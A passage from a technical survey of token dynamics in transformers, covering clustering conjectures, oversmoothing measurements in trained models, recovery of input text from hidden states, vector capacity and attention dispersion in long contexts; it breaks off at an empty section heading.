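For other value matrices W, if the largest eigenvalue is positive and belongs to a single direction ξ, the first token turns towards either ξ or −ξ. Karagodin and colleagues conjectured that if all the eigenvalues of W are positive and different, every later token also ends at ξ or −ξ, from almost every starting position and for any query and key matrices. The token matrix would then have rank one without all the tokens being identical.

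Two papers from November 2026 address this conjecture. The abstract of *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2026) presents two-cluster behaviour as proved whenever the largest eigenvalue is positive, but the theorem in the main text is narrower. It assumes that all earlier tokens have converged to ξ or −ξ, and that W is symmetric with eigenvectors that do not change with depth. It also requires the query-key matrix to have a block form in which the scores favour other directions over ξ by less than 1/(2β).

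Under these conditions, the last token repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to ξ or −ξ as depth increases, except along one path. The theorem as stated does not rule out the token moving away in between. It allows the weights to vary with depth, provided they approach fixed limits.

Yi (2026), in *Attention Can Hold Tokens Apart*, disproves the general conjecture with two tokens in the plane. W multiplies the first coordinate by 8 and the second by 3, so ξ is (1, 0). The second token's score for the first token is zero, and its score for itself is 1.93 times the square of its own second coordinate. When the first token is at (1, 0) and the second at (−0.8, 0.6), the second token gives itself a weight of 2/3 and the first a weight of 1/3. Its attention output is

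1/3 × (8, 0) + 2/3 × (−6.4, 1.8) = (−1.6, 1.2)

This is twice the token's own vector, so attention does not change its direction. The position is also stable. If the second token drifts towards −ξ, its second coordinate shrinks, so it attends less to itself and the first token pulls it back. If it drifts the other way, it attends more to itself, and W pushes it back towards −ξ.

In 38% of 20,000 simulated runs from random starting positions, the second token ended away from both ξ and −ξ. Yi proves that the position also attracts nearby tokens when the layers are separate steps of any size, each followed by normalization, so the effect does not depend on continuous time. In another example, three tokens stay at least 90° apart.

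These examples contradict the conjecture that the value matrix alone determines where tokens end up. They are consistent with the theorem of Karagodin and colleagues, which assumes the value matrix is the identity, and with the theorem of Nguyen and colleagues, whose block condition they violate. Yi shows that the block condition is close to necessary, since for every score gap above 1/(2β) there are examples in which a token settles away from both ξ and −ξ.

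When several directions share the largest eigenvalue of W, eventual collapse becomes likely again. A token can then move sideways out of a position like (−0.8, 0.6), and Yi proves that every equilibrium is unstable except those in which all tokens coincide. Convergence to one cluster from almost every starting arrangement follows if there are no more tokens than directions sharing the largest eigenvalue, or if only one direction has a different eigenvalue. Karagodin and colleagues had conjectured that this convergence holds more generally, which remains unproven.

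Whether causal attention with normalization eventually collapses therefore depends on the weights. The examples from Wu and colleagues and from Yi never collapse in their respective models, whereas metastable clusters eventually merge.

### From fixed weights to trained models

Most of the particle results use one head with the same weights at every depth, which lets the first token settle on a single direction ξ. Most trained models have many heads and different weights in each layer. Yi also points out that a real head's value map has limited rank and that position encodings change the scores. He concludes that the results do not predict how many clusters a particular language model forms. Nguyen and colleagues likewise think their block condition is unlikely to hold exactly in a pretrained transformer.

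Not every collapse theorem requires shared weights. The theorems of Wu and colleagues let the weights differ between layers, but they omit residual connections and MLPs. Each theorem therefore leaves out something that affects smoothing in a trained model.

These analyses also leave out training. In *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers*, Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi (2026) keep the attention weights fixed and train a simplified MLP to produce a desired arrangement of tokens at the last layer. Training penalizes large MLP weights, and the penalty is lower when attention clusters the tokens through most of the network and the MLP moves them only near the end.

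For a network of total depth T with the best possible MLP weights, Isobe and colleagues prove that the energy gap between the tokens and a clustered state is at most

C(e^(−at) + e^(−a(T − t)))

where C and a are positive constants. The bound is small in the middle of a deep network and larger at both ends. It therefore forces clustering in the middle but only permits an escape at the end. A separate theorem gives conditions under which escape occurs, but it covers only tokens that start in a clustered state and an MLP after a single training step. Simulations of 64 tokens on a circle produced clustering followed by escape, although the strength of the escape depended on the training target. Isobe and colleagues do not present these simulations as measurements of pretrained transformers.

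Some measurements of trained models look like clustering. Rigollet's histograms show that in ALBERT XLarge, the dot products between normalized token vectors concentrate near 1 by layer 48. ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, which makes it unusually close to the particle model. But MLPs can also raise these dot products by adding a component that all tokens share, so the histograms do not show that attention caused the increase.

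*Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding* (2025) reports groups of tokens that move in similar directions through the later layers of a 24-layer language model. The evidence comes from two-dimensional projections, which can make different directions look alike. The model had MLPs and normalization, but its weights were constrained to fit the theory. GPT-2 showed similar groups without such constraints.

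Wu and colleagues measured trained BERT, GPT-2, T5 and ALBERT models and found that the tokens gathered in a narrow range of directions without becoming identical. The absolute cosine similarity between tokens rose with depth in all four models, but the token matrices largely kept full rank, and their smallest singular values stayed well above zero.

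## Token similarity and recoverable information in trained models

Wu and colleagues found that token vectors in BERT and GPT-2 pointed in similar directions but remained distinct. This similarity could be harmless, or the vectors in deep layers could have lost information about which word was in which position. Similarity measurements alone cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because they describe only how the vectors lie relative to one another. Other experiments test whether the input can be recovered from those vectors, or whether the model still uses the information in them.

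### BERT and vision transformers

Shi, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Over-smoothing in BERT from the Perspective of Graph*, ran 12-layer versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on Wikipedia biographies. All three models had been fine-tuned on a question-answering dataset. The tokens differed clearly at the input, but by the last layer their average cosine similarity was high, above 0.9 in RoBERTa and ALBERT.

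Shi and colleagues compared token similarity at each layer of an ALBERT model with the error rate of a classifier trained on that layer's output. The task was to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Layer 10 had the lowest similarity and the lowest error, and both rose in layers 11 and 12. They conclude that similar tokens are harder to distinguish and that this hurts performance. The evidence is thin because it rests on the last two layers of one model on one task. Such classifiers also usually take the vector of a single special token as input, and that vector can be informative even if it resembles the others.

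They also blame normalization. BERT uses post-layer normalization, and they prove that a layer brings the tokens closer to identical whenever

σ₁σ₂ > (1 + s²)(1 + √λ · hs)

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the smallest standard deviations by which the layer's two normalizations divide, h is the number of heads, s is the largest singular value of any weight matrix, and λ reflects how much of the difference between tokens remains after attention. To check the condition in trained models, Shi and colleagues neglected s and compared σ₁σ₂ with 1. The product exceeded 1 for every example in one dataset and for some examples in two others. This does not show that the condition holds, because even a small s can raise the threshold well above 1. With 12 heads and λ = 1, an s of 0.1 raises it to 2.2.

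They also found that BERT's attention matrices were very similar from layer to layer throughout the last eight layers. Making layers 5 to 12 share one attention matrix lowered the average score on GLUE, a set of language tasks, only from 83.8 to 83.4. Sharing one across all 12 layers lowered it to 80.9. The graph theorems that assume a fixed mixing matrix may therefore describe BERT's upper layers better than its lower ones.

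Dovonon and colleagues measured distance from the mean token, cosine similarity and effective rank in a wider set of models. In four vision transformers trained on ImageNet (ViT-B, ViT-L, DeiT-B and DeiT3-L), the tokens grew more alike with depth. Effective rank stayed fairly high in the 12-layer models but fell further in the deeper ones. ViT-Ti, a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, showed the opposite trend on all three measures. Crammed BERT, a compact language model, alternated between more and less smoothing from layer to layer.

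Token similarity can differ between models with the same architecture and dataset. Zhang and Papyan (2026), in *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations*, trained a ViT-B on ImageNet with a newer recipe and found that cosine similarity between tokens stayed low at every layer. Token similarity therefore seems to depend on the training recipe as well as the number of layers.

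### Changes within a layer

Dovonon and colleagues also measured how much each part of a layer changes the tokens. The table lists their measurements for the six models whose weights they left unrestricted and whose depth profiles they plotted.

| Model | Effective rank, normalization | Effective rank, attention | Effective rank, MLP | Cosine similarity, attention | Distance from the mean, attention |
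|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Ti | +0.6 | −0.2 | +5.2 | +0.04 | −0.17 |
| ViT-B | +10.4 | −10.2 | −10.3 | +0.16 | −0.54 |
| DeiT-B | +12.4 | −14.3 | −8.8 | +0.19 | −0.96 |
| ViT-L | +17.7 | −18.7 | −17.3 | +0.07 | +0.01 |
| DeiT3-L | +19.2 | −16.9 | −21.1 | +0.21 | −1.01 |
| Crammed BERT | +6.1 | −5.9 | −6.5 | +0.26 | +0.99 |

Normalization raised effective rank in all 13 models examined, including those with restricted value weights. Attention lowered effective rank in 11 models and raised cosine similarity in 11, but it reduced the distance from the mean in only nine.

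Most of this agrees with the description of attention as a low-pass filter, but the sizes of the changes need careful interpretation. A layer of ViT-B contains two normalizations, one attention block and one MLP, so its changes in rank add up to 2 × 10.4 − 10.2 − 10.3, or about +0.3. They probably nearly cancel because ViT-B uses pre-layer normalization, so each block takes a normalized copy of the stream as input and its output is added back to the stream. If the copy has a higher rank than the stream, this last step will look like a large loss of rank, whatever the block computes. It may account for some of the loss that the table assigns to attention and MLPs.

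In Crammed BERT, attention made the tokens more similar in direction but moved them further from their mean. Both can happen at once because cosine similarity doesn't depend on length. For example, four tokens pointing the same way, with lengths 10, 1, 1 and 1, have a cosine similarity of 1 but a relative distance from the mean of 1.2. Attention would produce the pattern in the table if it lengthened a few tokens much more than the rest.

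Arroyo and colleagues plotted the absolute eigenvalues of the attention matrices for several early-layer heads in Gemma 7B, an open-weight language model from Google. They concluded that these heads are often highly contractive, meaning that most of these values are well below 1. Applying such a matrix repeatedly would quickly remove the differences between tokens.

Gemma uses a causal mask, so the eigenvalues of its attention matrices are the weights that tokens give themselves. If every token after the first attends only to its predecessor, the matrix has one eigenvalue of 1 and the rest are 0. Yet applying this matrix once doesn't average any tokens. It moves each token's content one position along and drops only the last token's content. Arroyo and colleagues show a previous-token head of this kind in Gemma 7B, as well as a head in which tokens attend to themselves. Low eigenvalues therefore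 show that a head draws mainly on other tokens, but not whether it averages them.

### Recent open-weight language models

*ShiftRAG* (2026) examines language models as encoders for document search, which benefits from token vectors that stay distinct. It reports that in Gemma2-9B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the covariance between different tokens' vectors rises and effective rank falls, most clearly in the late layers. Models trained for both retrieval and text generation generally had higher covariance and lower rank in deep layers than the models they started from. The falling rank is the stronger evidence, because covariance can also rise when vectors get longer, as they usually do in the residual stream.

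An average over all tokens can hide which tokens are becoming alike. *OrthoRank* (2025) tracked individual pairs in five Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Tokens at positions 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 all grew more similar to the first token from layer to layer, but showed no consistent trend towards the token at position 50. The first token is special because it often acts as an attention sink, receiving much of the attention while contributing little content.

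If all tokens were converging on one vector, their similarity to token 50 should also have risen. A smaller shared component can explain both observations. If two ordinary tokens each have a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the first token, and are otherwise unrelated, their similarity with each other is only 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Other changes between layers could easily hide an effect that small.

*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compares cosine similarity in Llama, Mistral and Pythia models with two other quantities: intrinsic dimension, which estimates how many coordinates are needed to describe where the vectors lie, and the distance from each vector to its nearest neighbour. Cosine similarity followed a very different pattern across layers from either quantity and could not explain their changes, so it is a poor substitute for measuring them.

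### Why the measures disagree

A large component that all tokens share raises cosine similarity, whatever the rest of each vector contains. For example, 128 token vectors of length 1 could each have 95% of their squared length along one shared direction. The remaining 5% could point in a separate perpendicular direction for every token, or it could lie along a single direction for all of them, with half the tokens on each side.

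| Measure | A separate direction for each token | One direction, two sides |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Distance from the mean token | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Stable rank | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Effective rank | 59 | 1.6 |

Removing the shared direction in the first case leaves 128 perpendicular vectors, so every token is easy to identify. In the second case it leaves two groups, each made up of identical tokens. Three of the four measures have the same values in both cases. Effective rank differs because it gives weak directions more weight than stable rank does. This explains how Wu and colleagues could find rising cosine similarity in token matrices that largely kept full rank.

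Effective rank has its own weakness, since it also counts directions that are irrelevant to the task. Zhang and Papyan modified attention heads, which made tokens within an image more alike in the deeper layers. ImageNet accuracy rose from 81.5% to 82.3% when they modified all 12 heads in each layer, and to 82.7% when they modified only three. A language model with 1.45 billion parameters also predicted text slightly better after the change, although fewer directions accounted for 99% of the variance in its token vectors.

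All patches of an image share one label, so a classifier can safely lose differences between patches that are irrelevant to it. The modification may have helped for other reasons too, and on ImageNet the most strongly smoothed models were not the best. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that greater similarity always reduces accuracy. Low similarity can also indicate a problem. *The Devil is in the Spectrum* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "isolation collapse" for tokens that stay different because distant parts of the text have exchanged too little information.

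### Four separate claims

Discussions of oversmoothing often move from similarity to a stronger claim without further evidence. Each claim needs its own test.

| Claim | What would establish it |
|---|---|
| Token vectors are similar | High cosine similarity or a small distance from the mean |
| Token vectors are identical | A distance of exactly zero at the precision in use |
| The input is unrecoverable | Proof that different inputs give the same vectors, or vectors too close to tell apart |
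| The model no longer uses the information | Predictions that stay the same after someone removes or changes it |

All the measurements so far in this section concern the first claim. If a decoder recovers the input, that refutes the third claim for the inputs tested but leaves the fourth open. Failure to recover the input does not establish the third claim, because a better decoder might succeed.

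### Identifying tokens in BERT

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested whether a vector deep in BERT still reveals the input token at its position. They passed 408 examples (21,723 tokens) through the 12-layer model. For each layer, they trained a linear map to turn the vectors back into input vectors, then picked the input token from the same example whose vector was nearest to the map's output.

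At the last layer, this procedure identified 93% of tokens. Without the learned map, the vectors stayed close to their own input tokens up to layer 4, and then the success rate fell steadily. So the later layers changed how token identity was encoded but mostly preserved it. Maps trained on one layer transferred unevenly to others. A map trained on layer 1 identified fewer than 70% of tokens at layers 11 and 12, but one trained on layer 12 worked even better on most earlier layers.

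The test was easier than picking a word from the whole vocabulary, because the map only had to choose among the tokens in the example, about 58 on average. The input vectors also encoded position, which could have helped, although Brunner and colleagues cite evidence that BERT discards much of its positional information after layer 3.

They then measured each input token's influence on each deeper vector as the strength of the vector's response to a small change in that token, divided by its total response to all input tokens. The median share from a token's own input was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth. In the last two layers, a different input token had the largest share at 30% of positions.

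Yet at the last layer, the linear map failed to identify the input for only 7% of tokens. A vector usually still identifies its own input, even when other tokens influence the vector more than that input does.

### Different inputs, different vectors

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that the map from a text to its last token's vector in a causal language model is injective with probability one, meaning that two texts that differ anywhere, even in one early word, produce different vectors. The theorem covers texts up to a fixed maximum length and assumes random starting weights, ordinary gradient descent for a finite number of steps, and smooth activation functions such as GELU.

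The proof uses the squared distance between the final vectors of two texts, treated as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning that near any point it equals a convergent power series. Such a function is zero either everywhere or only on a set of zero volume, a fact that Cirrincione's rank proof also uses.

Nikolaou and colleagues need only one choice of weights that separates the two texts to show that the difference between their representations is not zero for all weights. If the texts differ in their last token, the network can pass that token's vector through unchanged. If they differ earlier, one head can attend almost entirely to the first position where they differ. Random starting weights then have zero probability of giving both texts the same representation. Apart from negligible exceptions, a gradient step cannot map a region of weights with positive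 volume into a set with zero volume, so training preserves the result. There are only finitely many texts up to a given length, so the conclusion holds for all pairs of them at once.

The theorem shows that different texts need not end in identical vectors, but it allows those vectors to be arbitrarily close. In the earlier two-token example, three layers of attention reduced the tokens' deviation to 0.000000006. A difference of that size satisfies injectivity just as a difference of 1 would. Severe smoothing is therefore compatible with injectivity in exact arithmetic, but computers store weights and vectors as rounded numbers. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) extends the theorem to every layer and notes that such guarantees do not cover clipping and low-precision updates during training.

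Measured distances are therefore a better guide than the theorem to whether different texts stay distinguishable in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the final-token vectors of 100,000 texts, about five billion pairs, in six language models. They counted two vectors as colliding if the distance between them was below 0.000001, and found no collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between any two vectors was 0.001 after the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 at the end.

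They also took the ten texts with the closest vectors and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. In Gemma3-1B this gave more than 343 billion pairs, again without a collision. These pairs still cover only a tiny fraction of all possible texts, and a random sample can easily miss unusual ones, such as long repetitive sequences whose final vectors can become identical after rounding.

Von Strauss also found that distances grow with depth in Llama-3 and Qwen models, and attributed the growth to longer vectors. After he rescaled each layer's distances by the typical vector length, they stayed roughly stable across layers, so the growth does not mean that texts become easier to tell apart with depth. For the hardest pairs, the distance per changed token shrank as texts grew longer.

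Nikolaou and colleagues stored model weights in 4-bit or 8-bit form and found no collisions. Von Strauss rounded the vectors instead, and found no collisions at 8 bits but a small number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. These results are compatible. Rounding the weights produces a slightly different network, which can still produce finely separated vectors, whereas rounding the vectors reduces the number of values they can take, so two nearby ones may round to the same point.

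### Recovering whole prompts

Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a text exactly from the vectors at all its positions in one layer. Because of the causal mask, the vector at position 1 depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries candidate tokens until one reproduces that vector. With the first token known, it does the same at position 2, and so on. The number of trials is at most the length of the text times the size of the vocabulary, and usually far smaller because gradients guide the search.

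SIPIT recovered every token of 100 20-token prompts from GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying candidates in random order also worked but took over an hour. On Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights, SIPIT recovered 50 ten-token prompts without error and tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary on average.

This is strong evidence that each position keeps the identity of its own token, but weaker evidence about mixing. To find token 20, the algorithm uses the vector at position 20 and already has the 19 tokens before it, so it never has to extract token 1 from that vector. The algorithm could be relying mostly on information that the residual connection carries forward at each position.

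Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, show why a failed recovery is weak evidence that information has been lost. They also worked position by position with the last-layer vectors of GPT-2 Small, but searched over continuous input vectors and chose an actual token only at the end. They first recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly. With twice as many search steps and 10,000 candidate tokens instead of 2,000, they recovered 97.5% of a smaller sample.

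Most errors involved frequent function words, whose input vectors lie close to many others, while more specific words were almost always correct. In a direct comparison on 100 prompts, SIPIT recovered all of them. The vectors therefore contained the missing words, and the errors came from the search. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) reports recovering prompts of up to 4,112 tokens from the internal vectors of large language models, including vectors from deep layers, although the attacker again has the vectors for the whole text.

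### A whole text from its last vector

Recovering a text from its last vector alone is much harder. The theorem implies that this is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to convert the last token's vector into several input vectors for a second language model, which then generated an approximate reconstruction of the text.

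Researchers recovered roughly half the tokens in 16-token Wikipedia passages. They tested several layers in each model and measured word overlap between the recovered and original text with ROUGE-1, which ranges from 0 to 1.

| Model | Best layer | Word overlap | Topic match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 26 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Mistral-7B | 15 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9 | 0.46 | 0.89 |

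Exact words became harder to recover as passages grew longer, while the passages' general meaning survived better. Sentence structure was easiest to recover from early and middle layers, and meaning from middle and later ones. This pattern would fit a model that gradually replaces exact wording with information that helps it predict the next token.

These scores are lower bounds on what the vectors contain. Every score improved as Zhao and colleagues increased the training data from 10,000 to 640,000 passages, and also training the second language model added another 0.03 to word overlap. Some of the overlap could come from that model guessing likely text, although their checks indicated that the reconstructions relied mainly on the vector. The scores do not show that the other half of the words had been lost from the vector, only that this information is harder to extract than the identity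 of a token at its own position.

### How much one vector can hold

A vector's size limits how many texts it can distinguish, but the limit is high. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) calculates that a vector of 2,048 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 32,768 bits. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 128,256 takes about 17 bits, so such a vector could in theory encode about 1,931 arbitrary tokens.

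To test how much of this capacity a model can use, the researchers froze a language model and adjusted a single input vector until the model reproduced a chosen text from it. They recovered 1,568 tokens from one vector. Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, and Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors.

Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, found that the usual test was too lenient because it supplies the correct preceding tokens at every step, so an early mistake does not affect later predictions. With 1,568 tokens in Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy under this test was 99.96%, but it fell to about 40% on average when the model had to continue from its own output. They therefore added one token at a time and stopped when a fixed amount of optimization no longer produced a perfect reconstruction. They reached an average of 1,438 tokens,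 or 1,697 when they parameterized the vector differently.

The vector supplies only part of the information needed to reproduce this text, and the model's knowledge of language supplies the rest. Tarasov and colleagues measured how much the vector reduced the model's uncertainty about the text. The reduction was 4,391 bits for the 1,438 tokens, or about 3 bits per token, compared with the 17 the vector would need to hold the text by itself. Each Llama-3.1-8B vector has 4,096 numbers, so 4,391 bits is about 7% of its nominal capacity at 16 bits per number. Measured capacity also increased with the width of the frozen model and the number of layers it kept, so it depends on the decoder as well as the vector.

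Given these experiments, a single vector is probably large enough to hold the words of an ordinary paragraph, but the experiments do not show that a model stores a paragraph this way when it reads one. The researchers found each vector by a long search and placed it at the input. When a model reads text, attention and MLPs have to build the vectors in deep layers in a single pass, with weights trained for prediction.

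### Whether the model uses what it keeps

Tarasov and colleagues also show that a vector can store a text without being useful for other tasks. When they placed a crammed vector before multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell moderately but consistently, even though the original text was also in the context. When the model had to generate its answers, performance collapsed almost entirely. Blocking attention to the vector in the early layers restored the model's abilities, while blocking it in later layers, where the vector received most of the attention, had little effect. The vector let the model reproduce the text perfectly, but it did so by steering the model in a way that interfered with other tasks.

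Decoding experiments therefore cannot show whether a model relies on the information they recover. Brunner and colleagues' influence scores do not show this either, because they measure how an input affects a deeper vector, not how it affects the prediction. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) uses a more direct test called residual erasure, which removes a token's information from the residual stream to find the last layer at which it still matters for the final prediction.

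If erasing a token's vector at layer 20 leaves the prediction unchanged, the prediction doesn't depend on that vector in later layers. Those layers may still use the token's content, because attention could have copied it to other positions before layer 20. A causal language model must do some of this copying, since it predicts the next token from the vector at the last position. A token can therefore remain identifiable from its own vector at the final layer, even if the prediction uses only information copied to other positions earlier.

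## Attention dispersion as the context grows

An attention head must put most of its weight on a token to copy that token's content cleanly to another position. This is harder in longer texts because every additional token adds a positive term to the softmax denominator. If the head's scores stay in the same range, its weight is spread more thinly. This attention dispersion can smooth token representations within a single layer, without repeated mixing.

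### A fixed score advantage

Suppose one relevant token scores Δ higher than each of the other n − 1 tokens, which all have the same score. Its weight is

w = e^Δ / (e^Δ + n − 1)

With Δ = 10, e^Δ is about 22,026. That is far more than 1,000 but far less than 100,000. Solving for Δ gives the advantage that a chosen weight requires:

Δ = ln(n − 1) + ln(w / (1 − w))

The second term does not depend on n, so to hold the weight constant, the advantage must grow with the logarithm of the length, by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase.

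| Tokens | Weight with an advantage of 10 | Advantage needed for a weight of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 96% | 9.1 |
| 10,000 | 69% | 11.4 |
| 100,000 | 18% | 13.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 2% | 16.0 |

This dispersion smooths tokens by shrinking the differences between their attention outputs. If two positions attend to different targets, each giving its own target weight w and dividing the rest evenly among the other tokens, their outputs differ by almost exactly w times the difference between the two targets' value vectors. As w falls from 96% to 18%, that difference shrinks in proportion, and both outputs approach the average value vector of the whole text. The two positions do not become identical, because the residual connection still carries each position's own vector, but attention adds less difference between them.

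The damage from dispersion depends on the value vectors as well as the attention weights. A weight of 18% on the target may still be enough to recover it. If the other 99,999 value vectors are as long as the target's and point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, and their combined contribution is about a seventieth as long as the target's. If they share a component, it does not cancel, and a later layer has to remove it to recover the target.

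### Why sharp heads fail on longer inputs

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that dispersion is unavoidable in a standard transformer if the input is long enough. If a head's scores over n tokens all lie within a range of width δ, no token can receive a weight above e^δ/n. This bound approaches zero as n grows because δ has a limit that does not depend on n. A finite vocabulary provides only finitely many input vectors, so they lie in a closed, bounded region. MLPs are continuous, so they map such regions to closed, bounded regions, and attention only averages vectors, which cannot take them outside the region. Queries, keys and scores are therefore bounded at every layer, however long the text.

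The context length at which attention must disperse depends on δ. Veličković and colleagues ran Gemma 2B and 7B on a code file of about 4,000 tokens and found average ranges of 5.7 and 5.8. A head with a range of 5.7 can give one token at most 7% of the weight in a context of 4,000 tokens. But the widest range in Gemma 7B was 32.7, which would let one token keep half the weight in a context of more than 100 trillion tokens, so the theorem alone does not rule out concentrated attention in the sharpest heads at practical lengths.

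The theorem does not cover some designs. ALiBi, a way of encoding position, subtracts a penalty proportional to distance from each score. Scores then have no lower limit, and distant tokens add almost nothing to the softmax denominator. A fixed attention window also prevents dispersion, because the number of tokens each query attends to stops growing. In gpt-oss-120b, only the layers with a 128-token window have this protection.

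Training also does little to increase a head's score advantage beyond what its training lengths require. Veličković and colleagues suggest that once attention is sharp, the gradient that would lower the other scores further may vanish. A head that gives 99% of its weight to one of 16 items needs a score advantage of 7.3. With the same advantage, it gives that item only 8% of its weight among 16,384 items.

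In one experiment, researchers trained a small network with one attention head to report a property of the largest item in a set, using training sets of at most 16 items. As the test sets grew, accuracy fell from 98.6% with 16 items to 81.3% with 256, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384, and the attention weights became more uniform.

Dispersion is probably not the only reason for the decline. The largest and second-largest items lie closer together in a bigger set, so the head is more likely to give the wrong item the highest score. Always choosing the highest-scoring item would then return only the wrong one. Veličković and colleagues instead sharpen attention by an amount that depends on its entropy. Without retraining, this raised accuracy only slightly, to 57.7% with 1,024 items and 14.0% with 16,384. Fine-tuning Gemma 2B with the adjustment improved performance on nearly all of 30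 algorithmic tasks. The researchers call the method ad hoc because the theorem still applies to it.

### The spectrum of random attention

An untrained head hasn't learned which tokens are relevant, so its attention starts out diffuse. Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner (2024) calculate the singular values of such a head's attention matrix in *Mind the Gap*. They assume that the input vectors are orthonormal (of length 1 and perpendicular to one another), which requires each vector to have at least as many coordinates as there are tokens.

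Each entry of the matrix is then the uniform weight 1/n plus a random fluctuation. The uniform part contributes a singular value close to 1. The fluctuations point in many directions, and their largest singular value is about 2σ/√n, where σ depends only on the size of the random query and key weights. With σ = 1, the first singular value is about 50 times the second at 10,000 tokens and 500 times the second at a million.

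Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that a single layer suffers "rank collapse in width", where width means the length of the text. Their theorem states that the stable rank of the covariance matrix XXᵀ tends to 1 as the text grows, where X holds the layer's output vectors. X has almost n small singular values, which together remain significant, but XXᵀ squares them, and their combined contribution becomes negligible. Under the same assumptions, the stable rank of X itself tends to 1 + σ², where σ measures how much the scores vary, and the cosine similarity between two output tokens tends to 1/(1 + σ²). With σ = 1, these limits are 2 and 0.5. One shared direction becomes much stronger than any other single direction, but the tokens become nearly identical only if σ is small.

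The proof also treats all the scores as independent, although the scores in one row share a query vector. This is a reasonable approximation when the query and key vectors also have many dimensions. If their number of dimensions stays fixed while the text grows, the second singular value eventually stops falling.

Nait Saada and colleagues tested untrained encoders from the BERT family on sentences from their own abstract. The token vectors in RoBERTa were not orthogonal. Those in TinyBERT could not all be orthogonal, because each has 312 coordinates and some of the texts had more than 312 tokens. The gap between the first two singular values appeared in both models, and in TinyBERT the stable rank quickly fell towards 1 as the text grew. In separate tests of random attention layers, adding normalization and residual connections did not prevent the stable rank from falling.

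These results help justify the uniform attention that Noci and colleagues assumed for untrained networks. They do not show that trained heads behave the same way, because training can enlarge the query and key weights and align them with the content. Nait Saada and colleagues also propose subtracting the uniform part from the attention matrix, which removes the dominant singular value.

### A threshold for scaled scores

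If the advantage has to grow with the logarithm of the length, an obvious remedy is to multiply all scores by a factor that grows at the same rate. In *Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied how large this factor should be. Their simplest model sets the query, key and value matrices to the identity and gives every pair of tokens the same cosine similarity ρ. The layer multiplies the dot products of normalized tokens by γ ln n.

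A token's score for itself is then γ ln n, and its score for every other token is ργ ln n, a difference of γ(1 − ρ) ln n. As n grows, whether the token attends mostly to itself or to the n − 1 other tokens depends on whether this difference is larger than ln n, so the threshold is γ = 1/(1 − ρ). For ρ = 0.5, the threshold is 2, and Chen and colleagues' formulas give the following limits for infinitely long texts. The last column assumes that the tokens start at length 1 and that the residual connection adds them back at full strength.

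| Scaling factor γ | Weight on itself | New cosine similarity, attention only | New cosine similarity, with residual connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Above 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Below the threshold, every token receives the average of the whole text, and without a residual connection all tokens collapse to one direction in a single layer. Above it, each token attends only to itself, so the layer leaves token directions unchanged. Gradients through attention vanish below the threshold but not above it.

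At realistic lengths the change is gradual. Among 100,000 tokens with ρ = 0.5, a token's weight on itself is 24% for γ = 1.8 and 76% for γ = 2.2. Chen and colleagues also consider unequal similarities between tokens. If these vary between 0.2 and 0.6, for example, attention makes the least similar tokens more alike when γ is below 1.25 and leaves every token unchanged when γ is above 2.5. Between these two values of γ, each token can attend to a small set of relevant ones if the tokens form suitable groups by similarity.

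Above the threshold, tokens stop interacting because the identity matrices make every token its own best match. A trained head can give another token the highest score, and sharp attention then copies that token. Too much scaling would still be harmful if the head needed to combine several tokens, because the head would select only one.

Logarithmic scaling also does not apply in every setting. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (Bruno, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the equally similar tokens with random keys on a sphere in d dimensions and keeps the query fixed. As the number of tokens n grows, more keys fall close to the query by chance. To separate the nearest keys, the scaling factor has to grow in proportion to n^(2/(d−1)). When a text grows from 1,000 to a million tokens, this factor increases 32-fold in five dimensions but by only 25% in 64 dimensions. If the scores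 are instead drawn independently from a normal distribution, the factor has to grow in proportion to √(log n). Bruno and colleagues regard these laws as compatible because each describes a different set of competing scores.

Attention weights can vanish as the context grows without attention becoming a global average. If the scaling factor grows without limit but more slowly than the critical rate, every weight tends to zero, but the head averages only keys near the query. A head can therefore spread its attention over thousands of tokens and return a useful result, provided those tokens carry similar information.

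### Scaling scores with length

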